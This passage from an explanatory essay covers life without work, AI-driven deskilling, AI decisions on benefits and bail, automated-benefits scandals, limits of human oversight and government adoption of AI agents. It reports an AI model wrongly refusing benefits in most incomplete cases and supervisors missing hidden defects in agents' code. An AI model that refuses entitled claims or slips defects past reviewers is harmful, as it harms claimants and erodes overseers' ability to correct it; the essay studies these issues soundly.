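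Davidson thinks the slow pace is a reason to wait, since people will understand the problem better once it has begun and will have better AI to help them. That would be good advice if people's ability to respond stayed constant, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that it would shrink in the meantime, so that the evidence might become convincing only after strikes had stopped working and the officials who could run a ministry without AI had retired.

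## Can people live well when machines do the work?

Suppose governments ensure that everyone receives a comfortable share of what the machines produce, that nobody can take it away, and that votes still count. People would still have to fill their adult lives without jobs, and philosophers disagree about how good such lives could be.

### The case for giving up jobs

The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that work is bad for most people most of the time, often in ways they don't realize, and that societies should hasten its end. He defines work as anything people do for pay or in the hope of pay, so raising a child or building a boat for pleasure does not count.

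In a chapter from the same year, *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, Danaher criticizes the system of jobs as a whole, without claiming that the many people who like their jobs are deluded. He argues that taking a job makes sense for each person, but the result of everyone doing so is bad for most of them. For example, if ten colleagues want the same promotion, each can improve her chances by answering messages at midnight. When all ten do it, they have the same chances as before and get less sleep. Danaher also objects to insecure contracts, unequal pay and bosses' arbitrary power, and thinks technology is making all of this worse.

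Most of these evils depend on people needing the wage. A cleaner with a secure income could quit if her manager bullied her, so managers would have to behave better or pay more. Secure incomes might therefore fix much of what Danaher dislikes about work without abolishing it. To justify abolishing work, he needs a second premise, that people without jobs could live better than people with good ones.

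Danaher himself sees a problem with that premise. Machines able to do all paid work would take over the dull parts, but also scientific discovery and the relief of suffering, which give many people's lives meaning. Where machines only helped, they might make success too easy to be much of an achievement. His book lists this loss of achievement as one of five threats from automation. The others are a world too opaque to understand, constant distraction, manipulation, and people's decline into "moral patients", who receive good things but bring none about.

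People could keep up with machines by merging with them, using technology to enhance their bodies and minds. Danaher used to favour this, but now doubts that the technology will arrive in time. If it did, enhanced people would be employable again, and might return to the working life he wants them to escape.

Danaher prefers a life built on games, many of them in virtual worlds, along with family and friends. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts a rule against it. Danaher adds that a game must be trivial, meaning that winning serves no larger purpose. By this definition, making tables by hand would become a game once machines built all the tables anyone needed and nobody sold handmade ones.

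His main argument for such a life has four steps:

1. A life spent mastering a skill, such as a cabinetmaker's or a chess master's, is a good one.
2. Economic pressure distorts that life, for example when a cabinetmaker has to use poor joints to keep the price down.
3. A world of games would remove most of this pressure.
4. People could therefore pursue mastery best in a world of games.

The second step is only partly true, because outside demands can also improve a craft. A boatbuilder whose customer will take the boat to sea has a reason to get every joint right, which a hobbyist may not have. Danaher concedes that people would still compete for fame and status, which can distort a craft as money does. He claims only that the game-like world would be an improvement. He also denies that idleness is always a vice, since an idle person is at least free of clients and employers.

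### When effort has no practical point

A person without a job today still has practical reasons to exercise, study and cook. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines a "post-instrumental" world in which no practical purpose requires human effort, so even these reasons are gone. Hammerton's (2024) review of the book gives some of his examples. Tiny machines could keep people fit while they slept, and an AI could edit new skills into their brains. Parents might not be needed either. The Independent quotes Bostrom as writing that parents who insisted on "DIY parenting" might be slightly harming their children.

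Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and thinks a leisure culture could deal with it. Schools and customs would teach people to enjoy art, sport, nature, food and conversation, as some leisured groups in history have done. He spends most of the book on "deep redundancy", the loss of any practical reason to make an effort, and is fairly optimistic even about that. He thinks people could have intense pleasure, experiences of great beauty, and "artificial purpose", meaning tasks an AI designs to stretch their abilities.

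Meaning is harder to replace. In the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. Bostrom accepts that life in his utopia would fail this test, but he thinks a person can also be directed towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and that utopia would offer more to appreciate than the present world does. In his own theory of meaning, loving and appreciating the good is enough for a meaningful life.

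That seems too quick, because someone who spends her life admiring other people's kindness has something worthwhile, but less than someone who is kind. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never works out how much pleasure and beauty would make up for how much lost meaning, and without that nobody can tell whether the exchange is worth making. The answer also depends on which account of welfare is right, since a hedonist would see no loss.

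### Real stakes and being needed

Suppose two equally skilled and persistent women each spend ten years looking for a cure. One finds it, and thousands of children live. The other solves an equally difficult puzzle in a simulation where nobody was ill. Most people would rather have been the woman who found the cure.

Danaher answers that the skills, friendships and disappointments people find in games are real. He adds that ways of life are hard to rank because they combine different goods. This shows that the second woman can have a good life, but she may still have missed something.

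His better reply is that if self-driving cars are safer, it would be wrong to insist on driving and put other people at greater risk. By the same reasoning, if a machine could find the cure in an afternoon, a scientist who insisted on spending ten years finding it herself would be letting children die so that she could matter. The loss of achievement is real, but it is a poor reason to hold back automation when other people's lives are at stake. People could still take risks of their own, as mountain climbers do now even though nobody needs them to climb.

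Chess suggests that people can still care about mastery after machines surpass them. Computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s, and millions of people still study the game. But chess players compete with each other, and winning never served any other purpose. It is less clear that a mathematician would work for five years on a theorem that a machine could prove in a few hours.

People may also need to be useful to others. Teslo complains that people who assume human labour will end have almost no answer to how we would remain useful to one another. In Farsight's interview *Why We Shouldn't Wish Work Away*, the philosopher Jean-Philippe Deranty defends work partly because it binds communities together. Jobs make people cooperate with others they would never have chosen as friends, which hobby clubs do much less. Danaher replies that work keeps people from their families and communities.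 Both can be right about the same person, such as a night-shift nurse who sees too little of her children but is the only visitor some of her patients have.

Machines threaten our being needed more than our being wanted. The Independent mentions a child's drawing for her parents as one of the few things an AI could not do better. The parents could easily get a finer picture, but they want this one because she drew it. Much of friendship and marriage is like this, and would survive as long as people cared about who did something and not only how well it was done. The losses would probably be uneven. A woman with a large family might hardly notice them, while a man whom others valued mainly for repairing their cars could stop hearing from them.

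### What joblessness and free money reveal

The evidence on unemployment seems to count against Danaher. In *Marienthal* (1933), Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel described an Austrian village whose factory had closed. People had far more time to read, and the library had stopped charging, but loans fell by about half in two years. *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2004) used a survey that followed more than 24,000 people in Germany for 15 years. Satisfaction dropped sharply when people lost their jobs, and on average it did not return to its old level even after they found new ones. The study compared people with their own earlier selves, so the drop can't be explained simply by unhappy people losing their jobs more often.

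But these people lost more than work. Danaher points out that someone without a job today is likely to be poor and that others look down on him, which would not be true if everyone had an income and nobody had a job. Two studies support him. *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Clark, 2003) found that unemployed people in Britain, particularly men, were less unhappy when more people around them were also out of work. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found that unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied when they officially retired. Their days may not have changed much, but nobody expected them to look for a job any more.

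Stigma cannot explain all the effects of unemployment. Most families in Marienthal were out of work, so few neighbours could look down on them, but these families were also poor and their benefits were running out. Retirement is also an imperfect guide to life without work, because retired people can feel they have earned their rest, while a twenty-year-old in a world without jobs would have no career to look back on. None of these studies can show how people would live if schools, customs and friendships had developed for generations without employment.

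Trials of unconditional cash reduce people's poverty somewhat but leave the rest of their circumstances unchanged. In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month, whether or not they found work. They worked about six more days a year than the comparison group. They also rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the comparison group, although most people in both groups did not answer the survey.

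A larger American payment did reduce work. In the trial reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others received $50 a month. Those who received the larger sum worked an hour or two less each week than the others and spent most of the extra time on leisure. Related research found that their stress fell at first but the improvement did not last.

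In 2019 Danaher wrote that every basic income experiment up to then suggested that people do not become idle. The American result weakens this claim slightly, but working two hours less a week is far from idleness. We can learn little from either trial about a world without work, because the payments were temporary and too small to replace a good wage, and the recipients' neighbours still had jobs.

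### Skills that nobody uses

Skills fade without practice, and some matter even to people without jobs, especially the ability to tell when a machine's advice is wrong. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of the evidence, distinguishes deskilling, which is losing abilities, from "never-skilling", which is failing to acquire them in the first place. The evidence for never-skilling is stronger.

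*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower in a later exam without it. A version designed to make students think raised practice scores by 127% but made no measurable difference to exam scores. The experiment covered only particular mathematics problems and did not measure effects over years of schooling.

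Researchers at Anthropic ran a randomised trial with 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who had to use an unfamiliar programming tool. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz shortly afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people would need to supervise machines. Engineers who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who let it write everything, but these groups had only two to seven members, and the engineers had chosen their own approach.

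*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. Some participants solved problems with an AI that could give them the answer immediately. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning and set three more problems.

| Task | Solved unaided after using AI | Solved unaided without ever having AI |
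|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions again, with a test beforehand | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The first experiment probably overstated the gap. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people who could not do fractions could still meet this requirement if the AI answered for them. The second experiment fixed this problem with a test that everyone took unaided, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. People who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst.

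Participants who had used AI also skipped more problems. The difference was clear in the first and third experiments, but could have been chance in the second. The skipping matters more to Danaher's proposal than the lower scores do, because mastering a craft takes years of persistence. If constant help teaches people to give up sooner, they may find it hard to enjoy difficult games as well as difficult work. But Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and paid them the same regardless of their performance, so the effect may be little more than brief annoyance at losing the assistant.

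Evidence that experts lose established skills is thinner. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). The researchers compared 1,443 examinations that the doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) relays criticisms that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had lost skill.

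A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and in 27.2% after they stopped using it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was small, and every doctor went through the phases in the same order. It also tested something slightly different, because the Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it and may have got back into the habit of looking for polyps themselves.

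Relying on automation for longer may do more damage to people's skills. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used automated software, without AI, for more than a decade. After they lost the software, they could not remember how to do several routine tasks.

AI help can also build skill. Tsipursky reports on 5,172 customer support agents who used an AI that suggested replies during live conversations. They resolved 15% more problems an hour, and kept some of that improvement when the system was down. Perhaps they learned because they had to adapt each suggestion and saw how the customer reacted, whereas a student can copy an answer without thinking. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, and the agents all worked for one firm.

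In a world without work, people could keep any skill they cared to practise, just as some still ride horses and bake bread. Judgement is harder to keep up this way, because practising it means making decisions that matter and living with the results. A woman who lets an AI assistant choose her studies, friends and politics for twenty years may still play chess very well, but she will have had little practice in deciding how to live.

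## How well machines decide public cases

Officials decide millions of cases a year, such as whether a worker who quit can receive unemployment benefits, and often get them wrong. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 44% of refusals of American food benefits are incorrect and that error rates in the Department of Labor's workers' compensation system run from 20 to 40%. As of 2017, injured veterans waited five to seven years on average for the result of a disability appeal, and about 7% died waiting.

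The argument from performance rests on figures like these. Suppose an office decides 100,000 claims a year, and its staff get 5% wrong where a machine would get 2% wrong. Keeping the staff would mean 5,000 wrong decisions a year instead of 2,000. Anyone who prefers human officials has to justify the extra 3,000 to the people who receive them. The machine might also be cheaper, and it might treat similar claims alike, whereas today the result can depend on which official handles the claim.

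A lower error rate is enough to support the argument for machine decisions only if the machine achieves it on real cases, its mistakes are no worse than the ones it replaces, and someone can find and correct them. Whether an accurate machine would also have the right to decide is a separate question.

### Predicting who will return to court

The best-known evidence of a gain from machine decisions comes from bail. Under New York law, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial was to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm to predict this from the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age. They had data on about 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013.

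Nobody can know whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have returned to court. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this by comparing judges, since cases reach judges more or less at random and some judges release more people than others. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour they could observe, and had the algorithm choose which of them to jail until its jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. They then compared the results. They estimated that the algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more missed dates. It could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

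No judge in the study used the algorithm. Starting in 2011, Kentucky required its judges to consider a much simpler risk score. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Megan Stevenson, 2018) found that releases rose only slightly, and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits.

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan object to any system that uses machine learning to predict what a person will do and then decides that person's case based on the prediction. They list seven problems that such systems tend to share, and at least four of them apply to bail.

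A good prediction may not indicate what to do. A man who is likely to miss court because he can't afford the bus needs bus fare, but the algorithm only helps the judge choose between jail and release. The data may also measure the wrong thing. A court may care about crime, for example, but police records show arrests, which depend partly on where officers patrol. Social outcomes are hard to predict, too. When Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) invited 160 teams to predict how children's lives would turn out from thousands of facts about their families, the best entries barely beat a simple model with four variables. And a forecast is much harder for a defendant to disprove than a claim about what he did last year, especially while he is in jail.

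Judges also make predictions, and Kleinberg and colleagues found that they make them badly, so these problems don't show that New York should have preferred its judges to a machine. But the problems do suggest that courts have more options than choosing between a judge's prediction and a machine's. A court could send every defendant a court-date reminder and a bus ticket, and jail fewer people because of a prediction.

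Prediction also looks weak in some other public services. *Street-Level AI* (2025) tested whether language models' rankings of homeless households could predict which ones received intensive help. On a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.62, no better overall than the scores officials already used. But the test measured agreement with past decisions, and caseworkers may have helped the wrong households.

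These objections concern forecasts, but most benefit claims and lawsuits depend on whether past or present facts satisfy a rule. Researchers have begun to test language models on that kind of question.

### Language models against judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Spamann and Klöhn. The experiment varied whether precedent favoured conviction and whether the defendant seemed to deserve sympathy. The judges gave precedent little weight and were kinder to the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had.

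Critics said that a war-crimes appeal is far from a judge's normal work. Posner and Saran therefore used a car accident in their next study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), repeating an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 federal judges. In the case, a court has found that an injured passenger suffered $750,000 in pain and other non-financial losses. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska does not, so the judge must decide which state's law applies. Half the versions are set in a Wyoming court, where a firm rule requires the law of the state where the accident happened. The other half are set in South Dakota, where a looser standard requires the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both parties lived.

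GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, while the judges followed it 52% of the time. Sympathy for one side had no clear effect on GPT-5 or the judges.

This is impressive, but the 200 runs were 25 repetitions of eight versions of one case, so they are weak evidence of how GPT-5 would handle other cases. The size of the gap also depends on what counts as a right answer. If each version gets equal weight, the judges followed the firm Wyoming rule about 77% of the time but the South Dakota standard only about 45% of the time, and Posner and Saran are not certain that the standard has just one correct answer.

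The judges also chose the law without a cap in 69% of cases, though it was correct in only 54%. They had read a gruesome account of the passenger's injuries and may have thought the cap unjust. People who believe that judges should sometimes bend the law to do justice will count this in the judges' favour. That defence is weaker for a benefits office, where claimants mostly want officials to apply the published rules. It is also weaker because the judges departed from the law about a quarter of the time even when it was a firm rule.

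Different AI systems can decide the same case differently, which qualifies the claim that machines treat similar cases alike. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment that collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems on whether to break a contract when a better offer came along and the other side could receive full compensation. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Lawyers disagree about that question too, so models would probably differ less where a rule is clear. Still, a ministry that changed AI suppliers could change the law in practice without anyone voting on it. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that when an update to an agency's AI in effect amends the rule it applies, the agency should have to follow a formal process, as it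 would for an ordinary amendment.

### When the file is incomplete

The judges and models in these experiments had all the documents they needed, but benefits officials often do not. A claimant may write that she quit over "safety concerns" without saying what they were, and the right response is to ask her.

In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems notice when a case lacks a crucial fact. With the help of Colorado's labour department, they wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefit and left out such a fact in more than half. Four AI systems, given the same laws and official guidance, were right on 84 to 90% of the complete cases but recognised that something was missing in only 15% of the incomplete ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused benefits outright in 68% of the incomplete cases, though none contained a fact that would disqualify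 the claimant.

Instructing GPT-5.2 to hold back when facts were missing raised the share of incomplete cases it recognised from 30% to 90%, but lowered its accuracy on complete cases from 85% to 68% because it also held back on clear ones. Afane and colleagues did better by dividing the work among three AI agents. The first lists every fact the law requires, the second checks each item against the file, and the third reviews the result and either allows a decision or names what is missing. This arrangement was right 89% of the time on both kinds of case.

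Much of the original failure therefore came from how people had set the models up. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study, but an accuracy of 89% would still mean 11,000 wrong decisions in the office with 100,000 claims, more than twice as many as its staff make. This comparison overstates the models' errors a little, because a real office has many easy claims. It may also understate them, because real files contain conflicting and ambiguous accounts as well as gaps. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports that language models could trace themes through the files of a large Canadian child welfare agency, but could not correctly identify which notes were relevant to the agency's goals for a family, especially in complex cases.

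More recent models still make many mistakes on related work. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests how well models help people with American food benefits. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in October 2026, at 76.93%. Each test cost $3.95, which is cheap compared with an official's time, but a wrong refusal can cost the claimant and the appeals office far more.

Magesh and colleagues ran one of the few trials with working officials and real claims. Eight Colorado officials who decide unemployment claims wrote follow-up questions for 200 past cases, using an AI tool in some weeks and not in others. All eight called the tool useful, but it saved them an average of only four seconds per case, which could easily be chance. Reviewers who didn't know which questions had been written with AI saw no overall improvement in quality.

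The trial also shows how an agency could overestimate the benefit of AI. Reviewers preferred the AI's unedited questions to the questions officials had originally sent in 54% of comparisons, and preferred the originals in 31%. But they also preferred the questions adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. An agency that looked only at the first result would have judged the tool a success without seeing that adjudicators also improved on the originals without it. These adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, or may have had more time and taken more care. If so, the tool would help most in an overloaded office with many new staff, and the office might get a similar benefit by hiring enough people.

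### Robodebt, the Dutch benefits scandal and Michigan

Governments automated decisions like these long before language models existed, and three of these programmes did enormous harm. More accurate machines would have prevented some of it, but much of it came from the policies the machines carried out.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual totals. The software divided the annual total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,600 a fortnight for half a year, lost her job, and honestly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,300 in fortnights when she earned nothing, so the government would tell her she owed money and leave her to prove otherwise.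 The scheme unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

The software did its sums correctly, but the policy was wrong to treat an average as proof of a debt. Government lawyers had doubted as early as 2014 that this was legal, and the royal commission that investigated the scheme called it "neither fair nor legal" in 2023. Automation made the policy far more destructive because officials had previously checked about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and the new system could send that many letters in a week.

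In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, both the policy and the software were at fault. The tax authority made parents repay a whole year's benefit over small mistakes, such as a missing signature, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019. From 2013 a risk model also helped choose which applications officials should examine, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials received the high-risk files with no explanation of the score. Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection fairer, but even a family picked at random would have faced the same ruinous bill for a small mistake. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

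The clearest case of the machine itself failing is the fraud-detection system that Michigan's unemployment agency launched in 2013. It compared claimants' reports with employers' records and treated a mismatch as possible fraud. It then sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and recorded claimants who didn't answer within ten days as having committed fraud. Afane and colleagues write that the system falsely accused more than 20,000 people, and that one woman took her own life after the state assessed her $50,000 in penalties. The agency later reviewed the fraud findings the system had made on its own and found 93% of them wrong.

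A mismatch between two records doesn't prove that somebody lied. The software was deciding whether people had lied without the data to tell, and the language models made the same mistake with incomplete files. A better system would have stopped and asked for more information. But officials, not the software, set the penalty for fraud at four times the disputed sum and let the findings take effect without anyone reading them.

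### Why human reviewers miss errors

Human involvement didn't prevent wrong fraud findings in Michigan, although the obvious protection is to have an official approve every decision, usually called a human in the loop. Robert Charette reported in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that 44% of the fraud findings in which a person had taken some part were also wrong.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask. He also thinks the policies can do harm, because they make a faulty system look safe and let an agency blame the clerk who approved the system's output.

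Human review is difficult partly because errors are rare. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that people use AI systems only when they are very good at their task, which makes the remaining errors hard to spot. In the invented claims office, a reviewer would see 49 correct decisions for every wrong one. Suppose the reviewers catch half of the machine's 2,000 errors but also overturn only 2% of its 98,000 correct decisions. They remove 1,000 errors and add 1,960, so review raises the number of wrong decisions from 2,000 to 2,960.

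People also find it hard to ignore a machine's answer once they have seen it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which seeing a machine's score did not make people's decisions more accurate. In some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions, because people anchored on the score.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbot suggestions affected the accuracy of 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities who help people apply for food benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions. Those working alone got 49% right, and those who saw suggestions from a chatbot that was 96 to 100% accurate got 76% right. They would have scored at least 20 points higher by copying every suggestion. When the researchers supplied a wrong suggestion on an easy question, accuracy fell from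 75% to about 30%.

The caseworkers rejected too many of the chatbot's good suggestions and accepted too many bad ones because they couldn't tell them apart. Their estimates of its accuracy had a correlation of only 0.04 with its real accuracy. Human review therefore loses much of the gain from a nearly perfect machine and catches few of the mistakes of a less accurate one.

Human supervisors may miss a machine's mistakes even if they try harder to find them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote software. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, though they found far more defects on some than on others.

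Reviewers can also check only the cases they receive. Many agencies plan to send staff only the doubtful ones, and *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight then depends partly on how the system selects them. Staff would never see a claim that the system decided wrongly but with high confidence.

Better design could help. Afane and colleagues cite evidence that people can find and override a machine's errors when it gives clear signals of uncertainty. Their own system identifies the missing fact, so an official knows what to look for. Green proposes requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. That seems right, though the evidence they would need is scarce. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on oversight either uses artificial tasks or is largely conceptual.

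### When fewer errors are worse

The argument from performance rests on the number of errors, but it also matters who suffers them and for how long. Suppose 4,000 of the claims office's 100,000 claimants work irregular hours for several employers, and the machine misreads their pay records. All of its 2,000 errors fall on them, and it decides the other 96,000 claims correctly. The staff's 5,000 errors are spread evenly across all claimants.

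| | Staff | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions in total | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong decisions among the 4,000 irregular workers | 200 | 2,000 |
| An irregular worker's chance of a wrong decision | 5% | 50% |
| People with a wrong decision three years running | about 12 | 2,000 |

The last row assumes that everyone applies again each year with the same circumstances. A claimant whom one tired official misjudges will probably meet a different official next time, and the chance of three independent mistakes in a row is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. The machine repeats its mistake every year. A claimant might get through one wrong refusal by borrowing from a sister, but might lose their home after three in a row.

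The machine's errors may also be harder to correct. Suppose appeals correct 70% of the staff's mistakes, because a second official sees what the first one missed. If the appeals office relies on the same misread pay records, it might correct only 10% of the machine's. The machine would then leave 1,800 people with an uncorrected wrong decision, compared with 1,500 under the staff, even though it made fewer than half as many errors.

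An ordinary audit could miss this. In 500 random files, inspectors would expect to find about 25 errors if staff had decided the cases and 10 if the machine had, so they would recommend the machine. About 20 of those files would belong to irregular workers, and the machine would get half of those wrong. Sorting the results by type of work would reveal the pattern at once, but the inspectors would have to think of doing it.

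This doesn't mean the office should go back to using only staff. Once somebody finds a shared error, one correction to the software fixes 2,000 decisions, whereas 5,000 unrelated human errors have to be corrected separately. Better still, the office could have the machine decide the 96,000 ordinary claims and staff decide the 4,000 difficult ones, which would leave only 200 errors, fewer than either would make alone. To divide the claims this way, the office would have to know which ones the machine gets wrong. It could find out by having staff decide a random sample again each month without seeing the machine's answers, and it could publish the differences by group.

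If each wrong decision did equal harm, someone who cares only about total welfare might accept the machine even without these repairs. People who give priority to the worse off would be harder to persuade, because irregular workers are often poor.

### What governments are doing now

Nearly all OECD governments have adopted AI in some form, according to *Governing with agentic AI*, which an OECD working group of government officials published in September 2026. The group describes a shift from tools that answer questions to agents for which a person sets only the goal and the limits. Its members, who write for themselves and not for the OECD, expect real benefits but warn that the technology is developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep it safe and trustworthy. Because nobody approves each step an agent takes, people have to catch mistakes by monitoring exceptions or reviewing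 overall results, which makes audits like the one in the claims office more important.

US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in an inventory updated in April 2026 and classed 445 of them as "high-impact". Caputo points out that the government is reducing its expert staff at the same time. If the people who leave are those who could recognise a wrong decision, human review will weaken as agencies need it more.

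States are also adopting AI quickly. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) covers its use for unemployment claims, court cases, prescriptions and permits. Kansas rebuilt its labour department's system in 29 months, after the old one nearly collapsed in the pandemic. Machines now transcribe calls and decide some claims, which frees staff for cases that need judgement. About 90% of people seeking help can get it online, and new employees train for two weeks instead of eight. The old system was available only 65% of the time and clearly needed replacing, and people who can't get through to an office suffer too. But these figures measure access and speed, not accuracy, and Michigan's system was also fast. Other states are more cautious. Afane and colleagues report that Colorado has piloted tools to help its adjudicators, not replace them, and that New Hampshire is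 testing an assistant that gathers fuller information when people first file a claim.

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2026 its prime minister announced that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. Sharjah24's *UAE to deploy Agentic AI across 50% of government within 2 years* (2026), a report from the state news agency, describes these agents as capable of "autonomous decision-making and execution". The government's account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, says the cabinet has approved a first list of services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, and that the government will train 80,000 federal employees to work with AI agents.

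The programme has since grown. In August more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop on using AI agents in strategy, foresight and policy as well as services, according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). In November the cabinet approved a national strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, where ministries can build and run agents inside secure government infrastructure. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud among the companies that have joined it.

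The slogan at the August workshop was "Human leads, AI enables", which seems to conflict with agents that decide by themselves. The two descriptions could both be accurate if officials set the rules and agents apply them, but then much depends on whether anyone checks the results. The target is also vague. Sharjah24's *UAE targets 50% adoption of agentic AI across government by 2028* (2026) reports it as half of federal "operations, procedures and services". If a ministry runs ten services and one handles 90% of all applications, automating five could give machines nearly all of its decisions or hardly any, depending on whether that service is included. Neither the share of services automated nor the share of decisions made by machines would measure how many applicants receive a wrong answer.

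## Is a good machine decision also a legitimate one?

Suppose a benefits office has a system that pays everyone who qualifies under the law and nobody else. But neither the system nor the people who built it can give reasons for its decisions. A woman who left her job asks why the system refused her claim. The clerk can tell her only that it has been right in every case anyone has checked.

Reasons could help her even though the refusal was correct and they wouldn't win her an appeal. Perhaps the law treats leaving work to nurse a dying parent as quitting without good cause. If she knew this was why she got nothing, she could write to her representative, join other carers in a campaign, or vote against the party that passed the law. Without reasons, she doesn't know whether to object to the law or do something differently next time.

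Many claimants would accept this in exchange for perfect accuracy, especially if the alternative were officials who get one claim in twenty wrong. But the woman would still have lost something that greater accuracy couldn't restore.

The office may lack legitimacy, the right to make binding decisions for others. Pure instrumentalists think this right comes only from good results, so they would find nothing wrong with the perfect office. Pure proceduralists think it comes from the way officials reach decisions, for example whether the people affected can follow the process and contribute to it. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), prefers a mixture, because a pure instrumentalist would have to accept a court treating witnesses cruelly whenever that made its verdicts more accurate, and a pure proceduralist would have to accept a disastrous decision if the process was respectful.

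### Danaher's argument from opacity

Danaher uses "algocracy" as a neutral term for government in which algorithms make public decisions or tightly constrain the people who make them. A tax office would be an algocracy if its staff sent out whatever audit notices the software recommended.

He models his argument on one by the philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. In Danaher's reconstruction, Estlund shows how someone who cares about results could end up supporting such rule:

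1. Some outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and people should judge procedures by those outcomes.
2. In any society, some people know more than others about what the better outcomes are.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the authority.
4. Therefore, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when a knowledgeable elite is in charge.

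Estlund rejects the conclusion. He thinks a government must be able to justify its procedures to the people under them, in terms they can understand, and experts may be right without being able to do that.

Governments adopt algorithms for the reason Estlund's elite would get power, which is that they seem better at reaching the right outcome. Danaher thinks the same objection applies, perhaps more strongly:

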